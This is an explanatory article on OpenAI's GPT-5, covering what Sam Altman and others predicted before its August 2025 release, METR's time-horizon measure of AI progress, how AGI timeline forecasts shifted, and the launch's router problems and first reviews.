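# GPT-5 and the AGI timeline debate: what OpenAI led people to expect, what it released in August 2025, and how forecasts moved

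## AGI forecasts and the GPT series before GPT-5

GPT-5 is a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025. For more than two years, the company's leaders had said that the model would be a large advance and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most of what people can do, was near. Many reviewers found GPT-5 a modest improvement, and some commentators and officials concluded that AGI was further off than the industry had claimed. Whether that conclusion was justified depends on what people had forecast and why they expected so much from the next GPT model.

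### What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that beats experts in exams but needs a person to direct it throughout the working day would not meet this demanding test. The definition does not specify how much work counts as "most" or whether physical work is included. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which a system could arguably satisfy without being able to do anyone's job.

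An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive, ideally with a probability for each date. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two timelines are comparable only if they concern the same event, and often they don't. Wording alone can move a date by decades. AI researchers surveyed after GPT-4 came out gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but for the similar-sounding "full automation of labour" the date was 2116. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of several groups' forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists "unclear definition" as a weakness of the dates that heads of AI companies give. So when a chief executive expects AGI in three years and a forecasting site expects it in six, some of the gap may be a disagreement about what AGI means.

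### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each brought something new. GPT-2, released in 2019, was the first language model that could write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-3, released a year later, could do many different tasks from a written prompt without being retrained for each one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was so much better than GPT-3 that competitors needed a year to catch up. In *GPT-5*, a review of the later model, the forecaster Wildeford recalled that GPT-4 did very well on a bar exam and was a useful assistant to programmers.

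These steps came mainly from making the model bigger. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and developers found that using more data and computing power at this stage made the model more capable. Wildeford describes an implicit pattern in which each half step (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5) meant about ten times more "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a whole step meant about a hundred times more. By that pattern, GPT-5 should have been a plain pretrained model with ten times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. Wildeford doubted that the hardware for it would exist before the end of 2025, when the first phase of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, was due. People were therefore expecting GPT-5 to be a scale-up that OpenAI probably could not yet carry out.

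It was also unclear whether scaling up pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was much larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". According to Understanding AI, this was the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5, and OpenAI chose not to use that name because the performance was disappointing. Wildeford was less willing to dismiss pretraining, since GPT-4.5 lacked the newer kind of training that was by then improving other models, and nobody outside OpenAI had seen what a base model of that size could do with it.

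### Reasoning models

OpenAI introduced that newer training with o1, announced in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In December, OpenAI demonstrated its successor, o3, with benchmark results well above what people had expected, though Wildeford found the eventual public release slow and underwhelming by comparison.

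Two things made these models better. One was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. But it is an inefficient way to learn. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the model has to generate its own material, most of which consists of failed attempts. After what may be hundreds of pages of reasoning, the feedback shows only whether the answer was right, not which steps mattered.

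The other was inference scaling, which means spending more computing power on each question to get a better answer. Earlier models had answered almost immediately. Wiblin, relying mainly on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to the extra thinking time. The share is uncertain because the companies keep their figures secret and Ord had to work from public ones. It matters for forecasting because a developer pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every question. Developers could afford to go from almost no thinking to a minute of it, but going from one minute to a hundred would need more chips than the world has, at least for everyday use. If Wiblin's figure is right, nobody could soon repeat much of the leap from o1 and o3. Wiblin is not very confident in this argument, and points out that whenever scaling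 one thing stopped producing gains in the past, the companies found something else to scale up.

Neither ingredient gave the models continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. A new employee gets much better over the first few months, but a model's performance in the same job levels off quickly. Some people consider this the main obstacle to making impressive models useful.

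The largest jump since GPT-4 had therefore come out under the names o1 and o3. According to Understanding AI and Wildeford, o1 would have been the natural model to call GPT-5. Wildeford also mentions a rumour that OpenAI had at some point considered the name for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. A user moving to GPT-5 from o3 would see a much smaller improvement than one moving from GPT-4.

### How METR measures progress

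Measuring such steps requires a scale that covers both weak and strong models, but most benchmarks cover only a narrow range of difficulty. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed rating models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

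They began with people. The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, running from about one second to 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulation to run far faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length. (For 21 tasks the researchers had only estimates.)

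Next came the models, with about eight attempts at each task, every attempt scored as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers then fitted a curve of success rate against task length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each model: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. With natural logarithms, it is h × 4^(−1/β), so a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of actual models were four to six times shorter than their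 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, corrects several misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. In METR's example, GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

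GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds and o3 one of about 110 minutes, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time, the time it takes for the best models' horizon to double, at 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

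where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. Take invented round numbers: a horizon of one hour today and a doubling time of six months. Two years hold four doublings, so the horizon grows to 16 hours. Shorten the doubling time to four months and the same two years hold six doublings, which gives 64 hours.

Forecasts made this way depend much more on the doubling time, d, than on the starting horizon, H0. METR's announcement for general readers, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimates that a tenfold error in the measured horizons would shift the predicted dates by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at seven months each. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029. The steeper trend of 2024 and 2025 alone pointed to about 2027, but it was based on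 only seven models.

Time horizons had also grown a lot before GPT-5 came out. METR (2026) re-estimated many of them in January of that year on a larger suite of 228 tasks, and put the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and o3 at 121 minutes. The horizon doubled just over five times in the 25 months between the two releases, during which OpenAI released no new whole-numbered GPT model.

Some of that speed may come from how time horizons are measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases,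 and the models between GPT-4 and o3 passed through that easier range. In a separate analysis in March, METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

It is harder to say how far these results apply to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although performance on these was improving at a similar rate. They also gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour" task may therefore take an employee who knows the project only minutes.

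### Forecasts in early 2025

Reasoning models shortened many people's timelines. By January 2025 Altman was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more cautious, thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" quite likely within two or three. Wiblin attributes the excitement to the hope that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would also make models good at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event. Training models to follow instructions had earlier carried over in a similar way, to almost everything users asked of them.

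Forecasts from outside the companies gave later dates. At the start of 2025, the forecast for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2031. 80,000 Hours found that every group it looked at had shortened its estimates in recent years and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but it didn't consider any of the groups reliable enough to settle the question.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that two of the group's forecasters moved in opposite directions. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI fell from 2038 in January 2024 to 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, partly because models had scored higher than Lifland expected on a test of machine-learning research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had held a median of 2027 since late 2022 but pushed it to 2028 in February 2025.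 Kokotajlo attributed the change to an argument about the gaps that would remain between beating benchmarks and doing the real job, and suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made the argument persuasive.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. In it, AI systems take over all AI research and development during 2027, and each generation then builds a better one at an increasing pace, a process called an intelligence explosion. The story drew a great deal of attention, and many people took the year in its title as the authors' prediction.

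Their own medians were later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's pace had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A forecast's median can be later than its mode. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. The same co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Even for the story's first big milestone, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, 80,000 Hours gives the team's forecast as roughly a 25% chance of arrival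 in 2027. Both forecasters would move their dates later again that year, but even in April neither median depended on the next OpenAI model being anywhere near AGI.

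## What OpenAI's leaders said about GPT-5 before its release

Sam Altman made most of OpenAI's public statements about GPT-5, in interviews, in blog posts and on X, from April 2023 until the night before the launch. He also made statements about AGI that did not mention GPT-5, though readers tended to connect the two. Part of what people later remembered as OpenAI's promise came from outside the company. The dates of the statements matter because OpenAI changed its mind about which model to call GPT-5.

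### Denials and a rumour in 2023

In April 2023, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was responding to an open letter published that spring by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential threats to humanity. The letter called for a six-month pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, and Altman complained that an early version said OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out. Within a week, Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Altman was also playing down the importance of model size.

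OpenAI could be working on GPT-5 without training it. The company applied to trademark the name in July, and in November Altman confirmed that it was working on the model.

The rumour that GPT-5 would be AGI dates from the same year. It did not start with OpenAI, but Altman was willing to encourage such talk. In 2023 he joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, as the AI critic Gary Marcus recalls in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*.

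### The prediction of March 2024

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman which of GPT-4's capabilities were the most impressive. "I think it kind of sucks," Altman replied. The full exchange, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, is milder than the headlines it produced. Altman also called GPT-4 "an amazing thing", though he said it fell short of where OpenAI needed to get to. He said GPT-3 had amazed people too, but by then it looked "unimaginably horrible". He expected "the delta between 5 and 4" to be "the same as between 4 and 3".

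This statement is the most useful one for judging GPT-5 because it includes the size of the expected improvement. Anyone who had used all three models could compare the improvement from each model to the next, and early testers later did.

Altman was much more cautious in the rest of the interview. Asked when GPT-5 would come out, he said "I don't know." He said OpenAI would release an amazing new model that year, but he did not know what it would be called, and the company had other important things to release before a model like GPT-5, whatever its name. OpenAI had wanted better reasoning for some time, but Altman said "we haven't cracked the code yet". He also did not expect the company to solve the problem of models making things up that year.

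Fridman remarked that OpenAI's progress looked from outside like a series of leaps. Altman took this as a sign that the company was doing something wrong. He said its aim was "not to have shock updates to the world", and that perhaps it should release GPT-5 "in a different way". In the same conversation, he predicted a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI could avoid a shock from a step that large only by releasing the improvements in stages. It later did roughly that with o1 and o3, which left less of the improvement for GPT-5 itself.

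Altman's more cautious remarks got less attention. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*, reported that he wanted neither to downplay nor to overstate GPT-4, but the headline quoted his insult to the model. Within days, a rumour was circulating, repeated in *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks"*, that a "materially better" GPT-5 would arrive that summer, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

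Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5* collects similar remarks Altman made in 2024. He called GPT-4 "mildly embarrassing at best" and "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again". He also said with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4. This sounds bolder than his prediction to Fridman but commits OpenAI to much less, since a model only slightly better than GPT-4 would have made it true.

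### Orion and the missed dates

OpenAI's candidate for GPT-5 was then a large pretrained model code-named Orion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see it around mid-2024. On 20 December the Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what had gone wrong, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024).

According to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 since it released GPT-4. It had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months and costing around half a billion dollars in computing. Each time, new problems came up and the model fell short of the researchers' hopes. They concluded that the public internet did not have enough varied, high-quality text, so OpenAI hired software engineers and mathematicians to write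 new code and solve problems for the model to learn from, explaining their thinking as they went.

That remedy could not replace the internet as a source of large amounts of text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-4 had trained on an estimated 13 trillion of them. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day produce five million words, or about seven million tokens. At that rate, they would take about five months to produce a billion tokens, which is one thirteen-thousandth of GPT-4's training text. The new text might still have been worth having for its quality.

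The Information, a technology news site, had already reported that OpenAI employees considered the gain from Orion "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck*. So by the end of 2024, some people at OpenAI had reason to doubt Altman's prediction to Fridman, at least for the model then expected to be called GPT-5.

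Two other details in Seetharaman's report affect how far the public predictions can be trusted. First, investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October, largely because Altman predicted that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward" in all kinds of subjects and tasks, so the company had a financial interest in people believing him. Second, OpenAI had no fixed test for what counted as GPT-5. Executives would decide whether a model was smart enough for the name largely by gut feeling, or "vibes".

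### AGI and the Berlin panel in early 2025

On 5 January 2025, two weeks after the Journal's report, Altman marked the second anniversary of ChatGPT with a blog post called "Reflections". He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025.

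Altman gave no date in his sentence about AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) noted, and named no model. He also didn't specify which traditional understanding of AGI he meant. TIME used the demanding definition in OpenAI's charter, while VentureBeat used the looser "generally smarter than humans". Under either definition, a company can know how to build AGI and still need many years to do it. The forecast about agents was easier to prove wrong because it included a year, although "may" softened it.

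In February, at a panel on "The Age of AI" at the Technical University of Berlin, Altman asked how many people in the audience felt smarter than GPT-4, and several raised their hands. He then asked how many thought they would still be smarter than GPT-5. Fewer hands went up, or hardly any, depending on the account. "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5," Altman said. He added that he wasn't sad about it, because people would be able to do incredible things with the model, above all in science.

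Beebom's *Sam Altman* took this as a hint that OpenAI had nearly finished training GPT-5. Later reporting makes that very unlikely, since The Information reported that four months afterwards the company still had no model it considered good enough for the name. The remark was a forecast about a system that was not yet finished. It is also hard to test, because Altman did not say what "smarter" meant, and GPT-4 already knew more facts than anyone in the room.

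On the same panel, Altman predicted that AI would progress more between February 2025 and February 2027 than in the two years before, and that within a few years it would fit ten years of scientific progress into one. Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Just Made Some Eye-Popping Predictions About GPT-5* reports these forecasts along with "Three Observations", an essay Altman published just after the event. Paul Roetzer, the institute's founder, warned readers not to dismiss these claims as fundraising hype, arguing that in a 2021 essay Altman had foreseen much of what followed.

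One of the three observations bears directly on GPT-5. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence scales with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

I = a × log R

where I is intelligence, R is resources and a is a constant. On this rule the gain from one model to the next depends only on the ratio of their resources. For the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to equal the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as Altman had predicted,

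R5 / R4 = R4 / R3

Wildeford put the ratio for a whole step at about a hundred. So GPT-5 would have needed about a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute, and the step after it a hundred times more again. The formula is loose, since nobody has an agreed unit of intelligence, but it shows how much Altman's prediction demanded by Altman's own account of how progress works. (The other two observations concerned money: the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and the value to society of each further gain in intelligence grows extremely fast.)

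### The roadmap of February 2025 and GPT-4.5

On 12 February, days after the Berlin panel, Altman posted a plan on X that changed what GPT-5 would be (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI would next release Orion as GPT-4.5, its "last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning the last that did not reason at length before answering. It would then merge the GPT models with the reasoning models. GPT-5 would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and OpenAI would not release o3 separately. Asked for dates, Altman answered "weeks / months".

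Altman said the reason was convenience. ChatGPT users had to choose from a menu of confusingly named models, and Altman wrote in the post that "we hate the model picker as much as you do". The new system would decide for itself how long to think. Free users would have unlimited access, and subscribers would get higher levels of intelligence, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*.

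Marcus called the post a "positive spin on what looks like a major retreat". He argued that adding data and computing power had not even got OpenAI to GPT-5, let alone GPT-6. Orion's history supports his point about GPT-5. OpenAI had built a successor to GPT-4 that way, then decided that the result did not merit the name GPT-5. Calling the change a retreat is more debatable, because reasoning models had produced larger gains than Orion and putting them into the main product was sensible. But Altman presented the change as a simplification and did not say that the original plan had failed.

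GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February, with Altman's half-hearted introduction, described in the previous section. Fortune (2025) reported that at first only subscribers to the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT could use it, because OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to offer it more widely. The release was a stopgap that gave users something new between GPT-4o, the standard ChatGPT model at the time, and GPT-5. It also let OpenAI make use of a very expensive training run without calling the result GPT-5.

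Two weeks later, Altman made some of the most restrained remarks of the period to the business analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said GPT-5 "won't be super long". He also said the term AGI had become "almost completely devalued" because people meant such different things by it, and that the models of 2025 already qualified by many people's definitions. Thompson asked why AI had not yet made scientific discoveries of its own. "I think the models just aren't smart enough yet," Altman replied, though researchers were telling OpenAI that its tools made their own work much faster.

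The same interview shows that OpenAI had come to think of GPT-5 largely as a product. Altman expected a website with a billion daily users to be worth more in five years than the best model in the world. OpenAI planned to give GPT-5 to free users partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted enormous attention in January by offering a reasoning model at no charge. A system for free users has to be cheap to run, which presumably limited how much thinking time OpenAI could give GPT-5 by default.

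In April 2025 OpenAI changed its February plan, releasing o3 on its own and postponing GPT-5. The wait for GPT-5, which OpenAI had estimated in February at "weeks / months", became almost half a year.

### The last weeks before the launch

By July, people had spotted a reference in code to a GPT-5 test version dated the 13th of that month, and the technology site The Verge expected the launch in August, as *OpenAI's most capable AI model, GPT-5, may be coming in August* reported.

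Later that month, Altman described on the comedian Theo Von's podcast how he had been emailed a question he didn't understand. "I put it in the model, this is GPT-5 ..." he said, as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025). He said he "felt useless relative to the AI". The longer quotation in Storyboard18 limits that feeling to "this thing that I felt I should have been able to do", a qualification most headlines omitted. Many people had had the same experience with o3 or even GPT-4, and without knowing the question, nobody could tell whether GPT-5 had done anything those models could not.

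People who had tested the new model were less enthusiastic. Shortly before the launch, The Information published an account of its development, which The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises. Testing inside OpenAI had shown progress in programming, mathematics and following complicated instructions, and GPT-5 was better at judging how much computing power a task needed. But the improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Semafor quotes a passage in which one of The Information's sources said that the improvements "won't be comparable" to those earlier leaps.

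According to the same account, OpenAI ran into two problems with Orion. Changes to pretraining that had worked on smaller models stopped working as the models grew, and good web text was running out. As late as June 2025, OpenAI thought none of the models it was developing was strong enough to be called GPT-5. If this is right, the company chose the model it released no more than about two months before the launch.

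*OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (Reuters, 6 August 2025) reported similar views from two early testers. They were impressed by the model's programming, science and mathematics but did not think the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both had signed non-disclosure agreements and spoke anonymously. They may not have been independent of The Information's sources, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, their assessment contradicted Altman's March 2024 prediction about the size of the leap.

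OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. Two days earlier, Boris Power, its head of applied research, had posted "Excited to see how the public receives GPT-5", which made no claim about the model itself. Mashable found Altman's recent language careful and consistent with The Information's reporting.

On the evening of 6 August, after a press briefing about the new model, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, with no text. Asianet Newsable found the choice odd because the films' villains built the station. Field (2025), in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, describes how the post raised the excitement further, with one user on X comparing the mood to Christmas Eve. The picture made no checkable claim, but a company trying to lower expectations would hardly have chosen it. Reports of a modest upgrade had already been in print for days.

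### Whether OpenAI said GPT-5 would be AGI

Altman did not say in any of these statements that GPT-5 would be AGI. He came closest during a visit to Japan shortly before the Berlin panel, when, according to Beebom, he said that OpenAI wanted to combine the GPT models and the reasoning models into "one integrated model, the AGI". OpenAI soon named the combined system GPT-5, so the two statements, taken literally, together imply that GPT-5 would be AGI. But one reporter's paraphrase is weak evidence for this, and the reporter may have added "the AGI". When Altman described the merger in the written roadmap, he did not mention AGI.

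Others did link GPT-5 to AGI. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that "some believe" GPT-5 would bring AGI a major step closer, but added that several leading experts thought such models would never match human abilities. In July, Roetzer went further in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Is Nearly Here*, saying, "I think OpenAI probably believes GPT-5 is or will be AGI." This was a guess about the company's private beliefs. The article itself cited the story from Von's podcast and suggested that such a belief might explain why OpenAI was talking more about "superintelligence". Jerry Tworek, a researcher and one of the few other people at OpenAI to speak on the subject that summer, talked about a training method instead, suggesting that the company's reinforcement learning system could become the basis for AGI.

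OpenAI's own wording made the mistake easy, though. If AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans", and the head of the company does not expect to be smarter than GPT-5, even a careful reader could conclude that GPT-5 would be AGI. That conclusion fails under the charter's definition, which requires AGI to do most of the world's paid work, not just answer questions better than Altman. It is also hard to reconcile with Altman's remark to Thompson in March that the models were not smart enough to discover things by themselves. Few people who heard the Berlin remark probably knew about the charter's definition or the March remark. Altman never corrected the impression in the statements that reached the largest audiences, and OpenAI was raising money on expectations of this kind.

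OpenAI did not promise AGI in August 2025, so the complaint that it failed to deliver on that promise is wrong. The complaint that GPT-5 was too small an advance is much better supported. Altman predicted that it would be as large an advance as GPT-4 had been, and he kept talking in similar terms after people inside the company had found that the model built to achieve this would fall short.

### Whether o1 should have been GPT-5

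Some of the trouble came from the name. Understanding AI would have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which was the kind of dramatic improvement that a new whole number had marked before. Because OpenAI released o1 under another name, Understanding AI says, it still had to call something GPT-5 but had nothing that could live up to expectations. The company therefore used the name to mark a reboot of ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users.

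If OpenAI had named its models as Understanding AI suggests, GPT-5 would have appeared 18 months after GPT-4, as a clear leap in mathematics and programming. The system released in August 2025 might have been called GPT-5.5 or GPT-6, and few people would have expected it to show where AI was heading. The models' abilities and release dates would have been the same. To that extent, the disappointment was due more to how OpenAI numbers its products than to how fast they were improving.

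There were reasons, however, not to give the GPT-5 name to a reasoning model. OpenAI had built o1 and o3 on top of GPT-4o for specialised uses, and they did not always make good general assistants. Two people involved told The Information that most of the gains in o3's published test results disappeared when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers. The Decoder gives the example of a later version, o3-pro, which spent several minutes and $80 worth of computing on a reply to "Hi, I'm Sam Altman". Such a model would also have disappointed customers who had waited for a better GPT-4, so merging the two lines first, as the roadmap proposed, was a defensible choice.

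The naming argument also explains only some of the reactions. It can account for someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 and noticed little difference. But The Information's sources and the testers who spoke to Reuters compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and even with everything that o1 and o3 had added, they found the improvement smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

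## The launch of 7 August 2025 and the first reviews

OpenAI released GPT-5 as a set of models that ChatGPT presented to users as one. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Within a day, users were posting its mistakes and Altman had agreed to bring back one of the models it replaced. People soon complained that the launch was badly run, that the chatbot was unfriendly, and that the model had hardly improved. Only the last complaint, if true, could be evidence about when AGI will arrive.

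### Two models and a router

ChatGPT now had a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, called GPT-5 thinking, for harder ones. A program called a router chose between them for each message, based on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router after release on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. Anyone who reached their usage limit got "mini" versions of both models. The company planned to merge everything into a single model "in the near future".

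OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a technical document published with the release, describes the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model as the successor to o3. A third version, GPT-5 pro, used still more computing power on each answer and replaced o3-pro for people paying $200 a month. Developers who built products on GPT-5 had no router. Willison explains that they chose among three model sizes and set the amount of reasoning themselves.

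Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that OpenAI was making GPT-5 free to all ChatGPT users. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. Altman later said that the share of free users using reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% with GPT-5, and that the share among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan rose from 7% to 24%. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these figures in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. On a typical day, more than nine in ten free users still used only the non-reasoning successor to GPT-4o.

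How good GPT-5 seemed therefore depended on the router as well as on the models. Suppose the thinking model gives a good answer to a hard question with probability q_think and the fast model with probability q_fast, and the router sends a share r of hard questions to the thinking model. The share of good answers that users see is

Q = r × q_think + (1 − r) × q_fast

In a hypothetical case, the thinking model answers 90% of hard questions well and the fast model answers 40% well. Without any change to either model, users would get good answers to 90% of their hard questions if all of them went to the thinking model, 57% if a third did, and 40% if none did.

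On the first day, the "autoswitcher" that chose a model for each question failed. Altman wrote on 8 August that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Questions that needed the reasoning model weren't reaching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). A person who had always picked o3 from the menu could type the same question as the week before and get a quick answer from the weaker model, with nothing on the screen to explain why. Altman promised to show which model had replied.

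Besides breaking down, the router sometimes misjudged how hard a request was. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who had early access to GPT-5, described this problem in One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 it just does stuff*. He asked for a drawing of an otter using a laptop on a plane, entirely in code, which is hard because the model has to place every shape without seeing the result. About two-thirds of the time, GPT-5 treated the request as easy and instantly produced a poor picture. The rest of the time, it thought for six or seven seconds and drew a much better one. Altman's post also mentioned changes to the "decision boundary", the point at which the router treats a question as hard, so OpenAI evidently thought the setting was wrong even when the router worked.

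### What Altman claimed at the launch

At a press briefing the day before the release, Altman told reporters that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic". Semafor reported that he called it "a significant step along the path to AGI". According to Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025), he compared going back to an older model with going back to a blurrier screen after getting used to an iPhone's Retina display. Reporters also asked whether the scaling laws still held, the observed pattern of models improving predictably with more data and computing power. Altman said they "absolutely" did, though continuing would take "an eyewatering amount of compute".

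Altman then said that GPT-5 was not AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* quotes him as calling it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but saying that, by the definition most people use, "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". The only missing piece he named was continual learning, which CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025) quotes him as saying "feels like it should be part of an AGI". Even so, he thought that someone from the time of GPT-3 would see GPT-5 as a significant fraction of the way to something very like AGI.

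Altman was bolder at the start of the livestream on 7 August. He said GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, and GPT-4o perhaps like talking to a college student. GPT-5 was "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need", as quoted in Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*. The comparison restates his March 2024 prediction, since it makes the latest step look about as large as the one before. It also leaves out o1 and o3, which had already brought much of the gain. Altman had told reporters that GPT-5 lacked the ability to learn from its own work, which people spend years doing to get a PhD.

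The briefing was still a change from the first half of the year. In January Altman had been "confident we know how to build AGI", and in February he did not expect to be smarter than GPT-5. Neither remark strictly contradicts what he told reporters in August. But no earlier GPT model had been capable of continual learning either, so OpenAI did not discover this gap while testing GPT-5, and Altman could have mentioned it in Berlin. The public heard the warning only just before the launch, after two years in which people had been free to imagine something closer to AGI.

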